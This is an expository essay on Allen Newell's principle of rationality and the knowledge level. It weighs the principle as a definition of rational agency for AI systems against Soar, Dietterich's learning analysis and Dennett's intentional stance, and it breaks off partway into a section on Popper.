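# Newell's principle of rationality as a definition of rational agency for AI systems

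## What Newell's principle says

The principle of rationality is a rule for predicting what an intelligent system will do from what it knows and wants. Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University, proposed it on 19 August 1980 in the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Roughly, an agent that knows one of its actions will lead to one of its goals will select that action. The rule doesn't specify how the agent chooses, so an observer can apply it to a person, an animal or a computer program.

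Newell's principle could also serve as a definition of rational agency for AI systems, which the field lacks. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic AI systems, lists attempts to define "agent" from cybernetics, software engineering, reinforcement learning and philosophy, but adopts none of them because none is widely accepted. Newell's principle is short and applies equally to hand-written code and neural networks. But people disagree about what kind of statement it is. Some take it as a law about real systems, and some as an assumption an observer makes for convenience. Others want a definition that includes limits on computation, or one that depends on how the agent is built. Much of this disagreement comes from details of Newell's wording.

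### The knowledge level

Newell (1981) observed in *The Knowledge Level* that AI researchers used "representation" almost technically, for data structures and the operations on them, but used "knowledge" informally, for whatever a representation has. He proposed giving knowledge its own level of description.

Engineers describe the same computer at several levels. They describe currents and voltages in electrical components at the circuit level, operations on bits at the logic level, and operations on symbolic expressions at the program level, which Newell also calls the symbol level. Each level has a medium that the system processes, components that do the processing, laws for assembling components into systems, and laws that determine how the system behaves. A programmer can work at the symbol level without knowing any electronics, yet every part of the program corresponds to something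 in the level below.

Newell placed the knowledge level directly above the symbol level and claimed that it is as real as the other levels. The system at this level is the agent, the medium is knowledge, and the law of behaviour is the principle of rationality. An agent has a body, through which it acts on its environment and the environment acts on it. For simplicity, Newell treats the body as a set of actions. The agent also has a body of knowledge, which has no size limit and is never forgotten, and at this level there are no facts about how the agent stores it. Finally, the agent has goals. A goal is knowledge of a state of affairs in the environment, and it differs from the agent's other knowledge only in that the agent strives to bring that state about.

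An agent has no other parts at the knowledge level. At lower levels, variety in behaviour comes from putting a few kinds of part together in different ways, whereas at the knowledge level the arrangement of the parts makes no difference. Newell intended this, because an observer should need only what the agent knows, what it wants and what its body can do to predict it. People talk this way all the time. In two of Newell's examples, the speakers have no theory of anyone's brain. A diner cannot understand why a friend has not arrived, since the friend knows where the restaurant is and said she would come. Another speaker is sure that a man will fix something because "He knows about cars."

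### The principle and its two additions

The law is one sentence: "If an agent has knowledge that one of its actions will lead to one ..."

In Newell's principle, to "select" an action means to put it into a set of candidates, called the selected set, from which the agent then performs one. An observer knows which action the agent will perform if the set contains only one, but otherwise knows only that it will be one of those in the set.

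Newell adds two auxiliary principles. Under the one he calls equipotence of acceptable actions, every action that the agent knows will lead to a goal enters the selected set, the clumsy ones alongside the neat ones. If A is the set of actions open to the agent, the selected set for a goal G is

S(G) = {a in A : the agent knows that a will lead to G}.

The other, preference of joint goal satisfaction, covers an agent with two goals. The selected set is then the intersection, which holds only the actions that serve both:

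S(G₁, G₂) = S(G₁) ∩ S(G₂).

Newell's reason for the rule about joint satisfaction is that achieving two goals is better than achieving either alone. Under the main principle alone, the agent selects any action that leads to either goal, but this rule removes the actions that serve only one.

Small sets of actions make this concrete. Poole and Mackworth, in the textbook section *Prototypical Applications*, use a robot that carries parcels, mail and coffee around an office and has to make reasonable choices when its goals conflict. Suppose that such a robot is on the ground floor with a parcel for an office upstairs. It can take the lift, climb the ramp, use the service corridor, return to its charging dock, or wait. One goal is to deliver the parcel by noon, and the robot knows that the lift, the ramp and the corridor all lead there in time. Its other goal is to stay off wet floors, and a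 cleaner is at work. What the robot selects depends on what it knows about the floors:

| Floors the robot knows to be wet | Actions that deliver the parcel | Actions that keep the robot dry | Selected set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift lobby and ramp | lift, ramp, corridor | corridor, dock, wait | corridor |
| Lift lobby only | lift, ramp, corridor | ramp, corridor, dock, wait | ramp, corridor |
| Lift lobby, ramp and corridor | lift, ramp, corridor | dock, wait | none |

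When the lobby and the ramp are both wet, only one action remains, so the prediction is definite. When only the lobby is wet, two remain. An observer can rule out the lift but can't predict whether the robot will take the ramp or the corridor. Newell narrows such a set by looking for further, general goals, such as saving effort or cost. If the robot also wants to finish the trip with half its battery left, and knows that the ramp allows this but the corridor does not, only the ramp remains. When every route is wet, the intersection is empty and the two auxiliary principles give no prediction.

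The robot selects its actions based on what it knows, whether or not that knowledge is correct. If someone has locked the corridor and the robot has not found out, it still selects the corridor, drives up to the door and gets no further. In Newell's account, an agent can perform only what is physically possible, but physical limits affect what it selects only if it knows about them.

### Conflict, risk and the best action

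The obvious gap is that the selected set can be empty. Newell suggests letting goals include preferences, by which he means a liking for one state of affairs over another that does not depend on knowing how each would serve some further goal. A designer could rank delivery above dry wheels, which would bring the three routes back into the selected set. But someone has to supply that ranking, because no amount of knowledge about floors and routes would produce it.

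Risk is a second gap, because the principle covers only actions that the agent knows *will* lead to a goal. Suppose the robot knows that the corridor is shut. The lift would get it to the office by noon nine times in ten, and the ramp six times in ten. Most people would take the lift, but the principle gives no guidance because the robot does not know that either route will get the parcel there on time.

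Newell mentions the usual remedy, an expected value calculation, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. If delivery is worth 10 points, the lift scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the ramp 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the lobby is wet, the ramp is dry, and staying dry is worth v points, the lift still scores 9 but the ramp scores 6 + v. The robot should then take the lift if v is below 3 and the ramp if v is above 3. Its knowledge of the building is the same in both cases, and the choice depends on v, the value assigned to keeping its wheels dry.

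Newell thought that extensions of this kind, which economists and decision theorists had already worked out in detail, would never produce a principle that always determines the action. "No such principle exists," he wrote. He granted that formal systems of utilities can seem to do it, but objected that they succeed by crediting the agent with preferences so complete that they dictate every choice, and knowledge of the task no longer connects actions to goals. This is a good objection to a utility function fitted to an agent's choices after the fact. It has less force against the robot, because a designer can fix two values in advance and then, in many situations, rely mostly on the robot's knowledge of lifts, ramps and wet floors to determine its actions.

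The principle also has no notion of a best action. Newell compares it with Fermat's principle in optics, by which light takes the path of least time, but notes that Fermat's principle concerns an extreme value and his does not. If the goal is delivery by noon, a ramp trip that ends at 11:50 and a corridor trip that ends at 11:59 are equally acceptable. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) describes the far more demanding classical standard, perfect rationality, under which an agent acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has acquired. An agent can satisfy Newell's principle and still do much worse than a perfectly rational one.

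### Radical incompleteness

Newell used a short story to argue that a fuller account of what the agent knows need not close the gaps. Stockton's *The Lady, or the Tiger?* describes a king who tries accused men by making them open one of two identical doors. One door hides a hungry tiger and the other a lady whom the man must marry on the spot. The king sends his daughter's lover to the arena. She has used gold and force of will to learn which door is which, and she knows that the lady is a rival she hates. Her lover looks up at her, she moves her hand slightly to the right (Newell remembered it as a nod), and he opens the right-hand door. Stockton ends the story there, asking the reader which came out.

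The princess can signal the lady's door or the tiger's. Her wish for her lover to live selects the first action, and her wish that her rival not have him selects the second, so the intersection of the two sets is empty. The same was true for the robot with wet floors on every side, but the princess already knows everything relevant. As Newell put it, "The dilemma belongs to the princess, not to the scientist." She did choose, after what Stockton calls days and nights of anguished deliberation, so something in her settled the matter. But a description in terms of knowledge and goals may not be able to capture what it was.

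Newell called the knowledge level radically incomplete because a complete description of an agent at that level often does not determine what the agent will do. A complete description of a program, with its starting state and inputs, does determine everything the program will do. Newell chose the word "radical" because the gap covers whole ranges of behaviour, not just a few exceptions. To predict that behaviour, an observer has to examine the processing at the symbol level.

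Newell puts two different shortcomings under this heading. With the princess, the description gives no definite prediction, and in other cases it gives a false one. Newell says the knowledge level is good at predicting that people can find their way to their own bedroom, but poor at predicting whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up. The difference between the two shortcomings matters a lot to someone who wants a definition, because a missing prediction is compatible with the principle being true, while a false prediction counts against it unless the observer attributes the error to approximation.

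### What knowledge is, and who ascribes it

Newell defines knowledge more strictly than the roughly everyday sense used so far, and his definition includes the principle itself. He defines it as "Whatever can be ascribed to an agent, such that its behavior can be ..." An observer ascribes knowledge to a system from outside, in order to predict or explain what the system does.

Newell's definition of knowledge does not require truth. Philosophers have traditionally reserved the word for justified true belief, and Newell accepts that by their standard AI deals only in beliefs. A robot that takes a locked corridor to be open has knowledge in Newell's sense, because an observer must ascribe that knowledge to it to explain why it drives there.

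The definition doesn't pick out an object inside the machine either. Newell argues for this with a chess position. A player's move might depend on whether the queen can take the pawn now, whether it can do so next move, or whether it could if the bishop moved or the rook were taken. An outsider cannot say in advance where the list of such facts will end, so no finite table could serve as the player's knowledge. Instead, the player has a data structure and processes that draw facts out of it on demand. Newell summarises this as "representation equals knowledge plus access". At the knowledge level, the observer ignores the time and computation that access takes and credits the agent with everything that follows from what it holds. This idealisation causes problems as soon as time is short.

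In Newell's picture, an observer and an agent face the same environment. The observer ascribes some knowledge K and some goals G to the agent, and can see more or less directly which actions the agent can take. To predict the agent's action, the observer imagines being in its place with those goals, looks at the shared environment, and works out what it would do. The agent decides by running a symbol system S, and the observer predicts by running another, S′. The two systems may have nothing in common in how they are built, but the prediction is correct as long as both lead from K and G to the same action. Neither the agent nor the observer ever contains a physical thing that is K.

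The method takes little effort because most of what an observer needs to ascribe is knowledge of the surroundings, which the observer can inspect too. A receptionist who sees the robot's camera sweep past the wet-floor sign can credit the robot with knowing that the lobby is wet, without any information about its software. Goals are harder to ascribe because they are internal. Newell has the observer infer them from behaviour, because they are fairly stable, or learn them by asking if the agent is a human adult. An observer who infers both the goals and the knowledge from the same behaviour is close to arguing in a circle.

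### Defining, predicting and judging

People put Newell's one sentence to three uses, and they do not always notice when they pass from one to another.

Near the end of the address, Newell uses the principle to define rational, goal-directed systems as those that have a knowledge level. Real systems only approximate a knowledge level, so they are rational "precisely to the extent" that they do. Rationality in this sense comes in degrees, and a system that fully conformed to the principle would be fully rational.

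Most of Newell's address is about prediction, and later readers have often focused on that too. In *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, Young and West (2018) treat the knowledge level as a method for forecasting behaviour, in which the observer lists what the agent believes and wants, then applies the principle. They compare it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and with Karl Popper's rationality principle for the social sciences. In their version, the observer looks for the agent's "most probable and efficient path" to the goal. Efficiency is an addition, since Newell's principle favours a short path over a long one only if the agent has a goal of saving effort.

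The third use is to judge. One of Newell's everyday examples, "If you know that 2 + 2 = 4, why did you write 5?", is a complaint rather than a prediction. In *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989) made the same kind of judgment to assess Soar, a program architecture they had designed for general intelligence. They counted a system as intelligent to the degree that it approximates a knowledge-level system. Russell and Subramanian go further and word the rule as advice. In their paraphrase, an agent "should" take any action that it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals, where Newell had written "will".

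The change of verb matters when an agent fails to follow the principle. Suppose the robot knows that the corridor is the only route that serves both its goals, but it takes the lift. Someone who uses the principle to predict the robot's behavior has made a wrong prediction, and needs to revise either the principle or the knowledge and goals they ascribed to the robot. Someone who uses it to judge the robot has found a fault in the robot and has no reason to revise the principle. Someone who uses it to define rational agency would say the robot is, to that extent, less of a rational agent.

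### Five tests of a workable definition

Russell and Subramanian also say that a definition of rationality should name a property that designers can provably build into a system and that the finished system then shows in practice. People should have some reason to care whether the system shows it. A definition of rational agency that outsiders as well as designers can apply to AI systems should therefore pass five tests.

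1. Some possible behaviour could contradict it. An observer who watches the robot take the wrong route can always decide that it secretly wanted a ride in the lift. If every failure allows a repair of that kind, the definition fits whatever any system does and conveys nothing about this one.

2. An observer can apply it with evidence that the observer is able to get. Newell designed his principle for people who cannot see inside the agent. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes the case that outward behaviour is not enough, because systems with very different internal processes can behave alike, and that without a look at the mechanisms it is hard to tell whether a system has agency or how much. If that is right, a definition has to draw on internal evidence, and its users need some way to obtain it.

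3. It covers uncertainty and conflicting goals. Stalled lifts and wet floors are ordinary working conditions for an office robot, and a definition that gives no verdict under them will give none for much of what AI systems do.

4. A real machine can meet it, or at least approach it. Rosenbloom and colleagues concede that perfect intelligence in their sense would require a machine with no internal limits on its resources, which no physical system can be if it has to handle a wide range of goals with a large body of knowledge. "Approach" also needs a meaning strict enough to exclude a case that Russell and Subramanian describe, a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long about it.

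5. It separates agents from other systems. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) sets minimum requirements for this purpose: a measurable and lasting effect on the environment, pursuit of goals through planning over several steps, and some memory from one input to the next. Basic chatbots and models that process each input afresh do not qualify. Newell drew no such line. He thought the knowledge level useful for predicting and understanding "all computer programs", and a definition that broad would count a payroll program as an agent along with the robot.

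## The case for the principle as a law about real systems

Newell's knowledge level hypothesis is that the knowledge level really exists and that the principle of rationality is its law. He took this to be a scientific claim, which might turn out to be anything from "dead wrong to slightly askew". Dennett, by contrast, holds that the level is only a stance an observer takes. In a short retrospective about ten years after the address, Newell complained that nobody had taken seriously his proposition that the level "was not invented". If he was right, "rational agent" names a real kind of system, as "digital circuit" does, and a definition of rational agency could rest on the law that such systems obey.

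### Why a level might be real

Newell argued that each level of a computer applies only to a special class of the systems that engineers can describe one level down. Suppose someone solders components together at random. An engineer can describe the result at the circuit level because it has voltages, but nothing in it need keep high voltages apart from low ones. There may be no way to read the voltages as bits, in which case the circuit has no logic level. Having a logic level is therefore informative about a circuit, whereas a person can describe any object by its mass and ignore how it looks, so the fact that this works for a particular object is not informative. In Newell's account, nobody can know in advance whether any physical system has a proposed new level.

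Engineers settled the matter for the older levels by building systems. Given a specification at one of these levels, they can routinely construct a physical system that meets it. Newell calls this a technology, and writes that "Nature has a say in whether a technology can exist." He also wants two definitions of every level, one in the level's own terms and one that reduces each of its parts to systems at the level below. The two definitions have to agree. The hypothesis has some content because the reduction could fail.

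Newell weakens his argument when he calls the knowledge level useful for all computer programs. If every program has a knowledge level, the level doesn't pick out a special class of programs. The best repair uses his idea that systems approximate the level to different degrees. An observer can ascribe some knowledge to almost any program, but for some programs that knowledge only restates what they have already done. The special class is then the programs whose behavior in new situations it correctly predicts, though the boundary of that class is blurred. Young and West come close to this view when they read Newell as a pragmatist, for whom the reality of a concept is tied to its practical effects. They conclude that the reality of the knowledge level depends on context, which is a weaker claim than Newell's.

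### A law that leaves out the mechanism

At the lower levels of a computer, behaviour results from many components acting locally. The principle of rationality instead connects the agent's knowledge and goals directly to its action. Newell defended this kind of global law, which looks suspicious in a machine that executes one instruction at a time, by pointing out that physics has global laws too. His main example is Fermat's principle of least time.

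Suppose that light travels from a lamp in the air to a coin under water. It covers a distance d₁ in air at speed v₁ and a distance d₂ in water at the slower speed v₂, so the journey takes

T = d₁/v₁ + d₂/v₂.

The quickest path bends at the surface because the light saves time by making less of the trip in water. Minimising the travel time T gives the ordinary law of refraction, sin θ₁/v₁ = sin θ₂/v₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles between the ray and a line perpendicular to the surface. A physicist can work out the path from its end points and the two speeds, but the light does not compare routes. Waves and matter interact locally at every point, and these interactions produce the same path. Similarly, no single instruction in the office robot's program needs to have anything to do with rationality, and the robot may still take the route it knows will lead to its goal.

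The comparison with Fermat's principle shows that a global law is compatible with a local mechanism, but not that the principle of rationality is such a law. A physicist can measure the speed of light in water without seeing which path the light takes. Newell defines knowledge as whatever makes the principle of rationality work, so an observer can't measure an agent's knowledge independently of the principle. Physicists can also derive Fermat's principle from the wave theory of light, while Newell had no such derivation for rationality.

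Still, an observer can use the principle as a physicist uses a law, by deducing behaviour from a few premises. Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, does this for a monkey in a room with a chair and some bananas hanging out of reach. He supposes that the monkey is rational, wants to eat the bananas and knows where everything is. It also knows that it can push the chair, climb on it, grasp the bananas and eat them, and that it could reach the bananas from the chair. Dietterich takes as an axiom Newell's idealisation of logical closure, under which the monkey knows everything that follows from what it knows. The monkey therefore knows that pushing the chair under the bananas, climbing up, grasping and eating will achieve its goal, so by the principle this is one of the sequences it may perform. The prediction is weak, because other sequences might also work. But it requires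 no theory of the monkey's brain, and it would be just as good if the monkey were following a fixed routine without reasoning.

### What engineers do with it

AI researchers relied on the knowledge level before anyone had named it, and Newell treated their practice as evidence. The designers of a speech-recognition program might say that a table holds the knowledge of co-articulation, the way neighbouring sounds alter each other. They mean that some process could use the table to make the choices that this knowledge supports. They may not have written the process yet, and it may be too slow to use. The knowledge level lets them specify what a program should be able to do before they know how it will do it.

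Statements about what a program doesn't know also have a definite meaning. Newell's example is a chess program that can't avoid a tie because it doesn't know about repetition of positions. He takes this to mean that the program's current processes, run on its current data for any length of time, would never produce the move that avoids the tie. A programmer could test this by giving the program more time. If it then finds the move, it had the knowledge and was only slow. This is some of the best evidence for treating knowledge as a real property of a program, because the claim concerns what the program would do under untried conditions.

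Newell also used the distinction to sort research results. MYCIN, a medical consultation program of the 1970s, contributed mainly at the knowledge level. Its designers captured what medical experts know and processed it by adapting a well-understood method, backward chaining, which works from a possible conclusion back to the evidence for it. Hans Berliner's work on backgammon contributed at the symbol level. His program scored positions with many local scoring functions, and the score jumped where one gave way to another. A procedure called SNAC reduced the harm from these jumps and greatly improved the program's play without adding to what people knew about backgammon.

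All of this makes the knowledge level useful, but someone who considers it a convenient fiction could use it the same way. The case that it is real depends more on its reduction to the symbol level.

### From knowledge to symbols

Newell gave the reduction as a table of correspondences. The last column here applies it to the office robot.

| Knowledge level | Symbol level | In the office robot |
|---|---|---|
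| Agent | The total symbol system | All the software and data it runs on |
| Actions | Symbol systems with transducers, which link symbols to the outside world | Driving and sensing code, with the motors and camera |
| Knowledge | Symbol structures plus their processes | The floor map and the code that reads it |
| Goals | Knowledge of goals | A record that the parcel is due upstairs by noon |
| Principle of rationality | The total problem-solving process | Everything that leads from the map and the record to a route |

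A goal includes a description of a desired state, a record that the system desires that state, and, Newell adds, related knowledge such as useful methods and earlier attempts. The last row matters most for the status of the law. No component of the robot contains the principle of rationality, and an engineer who searched the code would find a route planner, a scheduler, sensor checks and a lot of glue code. Newell expected this, and compared the knowledge level to a baby's skin, which looks smooth to the eye but is a patchwork of structures under a microscope. The table assumes that the system has a symbol level, which is open to question for a neural network.

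The row for knowledge restates his slogan, "Representation = Knowledge + Access". Access is a computation, so it takes time, and each way of representing a body of knowledge makes some parts of it quicker to reach than others. The robot could store a finished route for every pair of rooms, or a floor plan to search. If both give the same routes, an observer at the knowledge level can't tell them apart, but only the robot with the floor plan has to search before setting off.

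A puzzle that Newell mentions elsewhere in the address shows how much the representation of a problem can affect the computation needed to solve it. Someone removes two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard and asks whether dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the rest. A program that represents the problem as all the ways of laying dominoes has too many to search, but one that counts colours finishes almost immediately. Every domino covers one square of each colour, and the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. This follows from the rules of the puzzle, so under logical closure both programs know it from the start, although only the second can use that knowledge.

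Newell attributed such failures to approximation, and admitted that this sounds like a "general purpose dodge". He replied that AI also has a theory of the symbol level, which describes how systems search for solutions and retrieve what they have stored, and so explains where the approximation fails. This is a good defence when the observer has such a theory. People use a crude one in daily life when they assume that others forget things, miss remote consequences and think less well under stress. Newell calls these mixed models, and says that they often do better than pure knowledge-level ones. Their predictions come partly from the law and partly from facts about processing, which the law was supposed to make unnecessary.

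### Rationality by degrees

Since Newell makes rationality a matter of degree, designers could treat improving a system's knowledge as a separate task from improving how well it approximates the knowledge level. A delivery robot with excellent planning but a poor map would be highly rational despite being badly informed. If it had a perfect map but often failed to use it, it would be well informed but not very rational.

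Rosenbloom and colleagues distinguish intelligence in this sense from generality. Generality is the range of goals a system can have, knowledge it can acquire and use, and interactions it can have with its environment. Intelligence is how well the system applies its knowledge to tasks within that range. A thermostat could therefore count as perfectly intelligent, because it always applies its one piece of knowledge to its one goal. A definition of rational agency for AI systems would need to include both measures, or it could rank a thermostat above a system that uses its knowledge imperfectly on much harder tasks.

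Newell gave no unit for measuring how closely a system follows the principle. An observer could count how often the system takes an action that its knowledge supports, but the score would depend on which situations the observer chose to test.

### Learning that adds knowledge and learning that adds speed

A law of behaviour should also cover systems that change. Dietterich tried to apply the principle to programs that learn by comparing the knowledge K₁ an observer would ascribe to a program at one time with the knowledge K₂ the observer would ascribe to it later. The program has learned at the knowledge level if K₂ > K₁, meaning that K₂ settles the truth of every statement K₁ settles and of at least one more. Dietterich calls a program deductively describable if an observer can predict its behaviour by deduction from statements that don't refer to the program's internal symbols. He uses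 these definitions to distinguish three kinds of learning.

Symbol level learning improves a system's computational performance without changing its knowledge-level description. LEX, a program that solves integrals, began with the standard rules of integration and tried them exhaustively. With practice it learned when each rule was worth trying and became faster. But an observer who credits LEX with everything that follows from its rules has to say that it could solve every solvable integral before it had any practice, so it learned nothing at the knowledge level.

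The principle handles deductive knowledge level learning well. In this kind of learning, a system gains knowledge in a way that an observer can follow by logic. Dietterich's example is MRS, a database that draws conclusions from the facts people type into it. A user enters the fact that all men are mortal and asks whether Homer is mortal. MRS can't answer until the user adds that Homer is a man, and then it answers yes.

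Nondeductive knowledge level learning adds knowledge that doesn't follow from anything the program had or received. AQ11, a program that derives general rules from examples, took 290 examples of diseased soybean plants and produced rules for diagnosing 15 diseases. A rule about all plants can't be deduced from 290 of them. An observer could preserve the principle by ascribing prior knowledge of soybeans to AQ11, but would then have to ascribe prior knowledge of every other subject it was applied to, which Dietterich calls absurd. To predict which rule AQ11 will choose, the observer has to look at the symbol level, where the program prefers rules with a particular form, such as those with the fewest alternatives joined by "or".

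Dietterich gives a smaller example in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, a later rewrite of the paper. ID3, another program that learns from examples, is given a small red square labelled "pretty" and then a large black square labelled "ugly". It concludes that red things are pretty and black things are ugly. Size would have separated the two examples equally well, and nothing in the knowledge the program had received favoured colour.

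An observer who knows what a trained AI system has learned may be able to predict its actions from the principle, but the principle doesn't let the observer work out from the training examples what the system will have learned. This is a serious limit on the law, because current AI systems get most of what they know by generalising from examples.

LEX raises a different problem, which chess illustrates. Under logical closure, a chess player who knows the rules already knows the outcome of every game, so a grandmaster's years of study add no knowledge. Dietterich finds this "very unsatisfying". He proposes dividing the grandmaster into two systems, one that knows the rules and could in principle search every game, and one that stores familiar patterns on the board. The second system gains knowledge through study. Whether learning counts as new knowledge then depends on where the observer draws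 the boundary of the system. That doesn't make knowledge unreal, since whether heat flows in or out also depends on what a physicist counts as the system. But to choose a helpful boundary, the observer needs some idea of the grandmaster's internal organisation, and Newell wanted a law that didn't require this.

### Soar

Rosenbloom and colleagues examined how well their architecture, Soar, supports different kinds of knowledge. Soar holds its long-term knowledge as productions, which are rules that add information to a working memory when their conditions match its contents. At each step, all the matching rules fire, and this repeats until no more match. A fixed procedure then tries to choose the next move using the preferences the rules have supplied. If those preferences are incomplete or inconsistent, Soar reaches an impasse, sets up a subgoal to resolve it, and searches for an answer.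 It stores the result as a new rule so it can skip the search next time. Its designers call this chunking, and in 1989 it was Soar's only way of learning.

"Access" to knowledge has a concrete meaning in Soar. Some knowledge is retrieved when a single rule fires, and some when several fire together. The rest requires a deliberate search, which is slow but can recover any of Soar's knowledge given enough resources. Chunking moves knowledge from search to the faster rule-based routes, so with practice Soar can use more of its knowledge in the time available and comes closer to the principle. Dietterich objects that chunking alone is only symbol-level learning, though he accepts that a Soar system that also takes in facts from outside can gain knowledge.

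The 1989 study found that Soar supports procedural knowledge (how and when to act) quite well, but its support for episodic knowledge (what has happened) and declarative knowledge (what is true) was less certain. For example, to see the nonsense word "gaf" in a list and later recall it when asked what was on the list, Soar needs a rule with the list in its conditions and the word in its result. But chunking puts into the conditions whatever Soar examined to produce the result. If Soar simply copies the word, the new rule can supply "gaf" only when "gaf" is already in working memory, which is useless for recall. The researchers avoided this problem by having Soar assemble the word from parts it could already retrieve, such as letters. An observer at the knowledge level would have predicted no difficulty, because Soar had seen the word and had the goal of recalling it.

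The researchers also reported that "the most important missing aspect" of their account was the relationship between Soar's mechanisms and the principle of rationality. Nine years after the address, Newell and his colleagues could explain in detail how Soar stored and retrieved knowledge, but they had not yet explained how its decision procedure and subgoals made it approximate the law in the last row of Newell's table.

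Soar is still in use. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes Soar agents in robots, computer games and large simulations, and states a key hypothesis that there are enough regularities above the neural level to capture how the human mind functions. *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*, a review of Soar as psychology, found it ill specified and judged that it failed as a unified theory when tested empirically. The working agents are evidence that engineers can build useful approximations to the knowledge level, but they don't settle whether it exists. The review doesn't rule the level out either, because Soar could be wrong about people even if the level is real.

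### Competence and performance

Newell's picture suggests a method in which researchers first interpret a system as a rational being with knowledge and goals, then work out what kind of mechanism could have them. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Representation and Rationality*, Kirsh (1983) examined this method and partly sided with Newell. Critics had said that knowledge is relative to the observer, because scientists ascribe it using a manual of interpretation that has no basis in fact. Kirsh replied that robustness is the mark of a real state, and that states of knowledge are potentially as robust as any in science.

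Kirsh was more cautious about the step from knowledge to design. A system might hold a piece of knowledge as a sentence in some internal code, but there are many other possibilities, and different parts of a system can use the same knowledge in different ways. He concluded that knowledge does constrain mechanism, and that the deepest problem for cognitive scientists is to state how. This open problem is awkward for Newell, who said that technologies realise computer levels and that a technology lets engineers build to a specification by routine means. Newell had no routine way to build rational systems from a description of their knowledge, and admitted that the prospect of a method for generating them was "mostly hope".

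The 1993 review *Unified Theories of Cognition: Modeling Cognitive Competence* makes the related objection that Newell's concepts describe competence and not performance. The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. In the common interpretation that Kirsh describes, competence is what a speaker could do with unlimited computing power, memory and time, and performance is what the speaker actually does. Newell called knowledge a "competence-like notion", meaning a potential for generating action. But he also called the principle a law of behaviour, which makes it a claim about performance.

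A defender can answer that physics also has idealised laws. A law for bodies that move without friction is still a law about real bodies, provided that physicists can say how much friction changes the result. Newell's theory of the symbol level is supposed to account for the effects of computational limits in the same way. This answer works when the relevant knowledge is easy to access, as when people find their own bedrooms or a robot picks one of three routes. It fails for chess, where the ideal player knows the outcome of every game but a beginner who has just learned the rules plays terribly. Limits on computation, rather than the law, explain nearly everything about the beginner's play.

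Kirsh expected the method to work best on structured tasks such as vision and muscular coordination, where the task limits what a system has to know. He doubted that it would work for deliberation, because too many facts might become relevant for anyone to list what the agent needs to know. The robot's choice of route is structured as long as only wet floors and locked doors can affect it. A general-purpose AI agent that has to work out for itself which facts matter is doing something much closer to deliberation.

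## The case for treating it as an observer's assumption

In a footnote to his address, Newell says that "it is we, the observer, who formulates the principle of rationality". He adds that agents only use the principle, and even then only approximate it. Philosophers who reject his realism go much further, holding that the principle is an assumption an observer makes to interpret a system. Someone who predicts what the office robot will do by assuming that it is rational has found a convenient way to think about the robot, but not necessarily a law that it obeys. This view is easier to defend than Newell's. A beginner who knows the rules of chess and plays terribly is a problem for a law of behaviour, but an observer can drop an assumption where it doesn't help.

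### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett describes three strategies for predicting a system, and often illustrates them with a chess computer. An observer who takes the physical stance works from the machine's physical state and the laws of physics, as a technician does when she traces a dark screen to a blown fuse. An observer who takes the design stance knows how the program works and assumes it will run as designed, so she can ignore the wiring. Neither stance is much use to someone playing against a strong program, because the calculations take too long. The human player takes the intentional stance and asks which move a rational opponent would make if it wanted to win and knew the rules.

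In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), which Young and West compare with Newell's method, Dennett breaks the strategy into steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

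The word "ought" extends the assumption of rationality to what the robot knows as well as what it does. A receptionist who sees the robot pass a wet-floor sign infers that a rational robot would now know the floor is wet, and then that a robot with this knowledge would avoid the lobby. Newell's principle covers only the second inference. If the robot's camera is broken, her prediction fails at the first inference, and she has to switch to the design stance to find out why.

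### Lecterns and thermostats

Anyone can treat anything as rational, but Dennett thinks this is worth doing only when it reliably predicts a good deal of behaviour that the observer has no other practical way to predict. For him, having beliefs is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour can be predicted this way. His example of a system that fails this test is the lectern in a lecture hall. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. It follows, correctly, that the lectern won't move, but everyone already knew that, so its supposed beliefs add no predictive power.

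Thermostats are a harder case. An observer can credit a simple one with a few beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or the boiler is on, and with a desire about the temperature. Dennett allows this but points out how little connects those beliefs to heat. With a different sensor and switch, the same mechanism would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving the thermostat several ways to find out the temperature, including an eye that can spot people shivering, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably freezing. Attaching this device to a water tank would change its internal states. Its beliefs are much more clearly about temperature, but no single improvement turned it from a mechanism into a believer.

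Dennett's criterion therefore makes agency a matter of degree, as Newell's does, but it also seems to depend on the observer. A heating engineer can predict the simple thermostat from its design and gains nothing by ascribing beliefs to it, while a house guest might find it useful to do so. Dennett replies by imagining Martians who can predict everything humans do from physics alone. They foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders shares, but miss that countless other movements, or a phone call, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Dennett takes this pattern to be perfectly objective, although an observer can see it only from the intentional stance.

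So he does not think that beliefs are fictions. He once called his view instrumentalism, the position that a theory is only a tool for prediction, but later regretted the word as a tactical error. Critics doubted that he could hold a position between instrumentalism and realism. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets fairly well, and nobody now concludes that planets move on epicycles. If predictive success is not enough to show that beliefs are real, they need some backing inside the system, and if they have that backing, Newell was right to treat the knowledge level as real.

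### Popper's nearly empty principle

The philosopher of science Karl Popper proposed a rationality principle for the social sciences in a 1963 Harvard lecture. It holds that people act in the way most adequate to their situation. He called it nearly empty and, strictly speaking, false, but still thought it tremendously useful.

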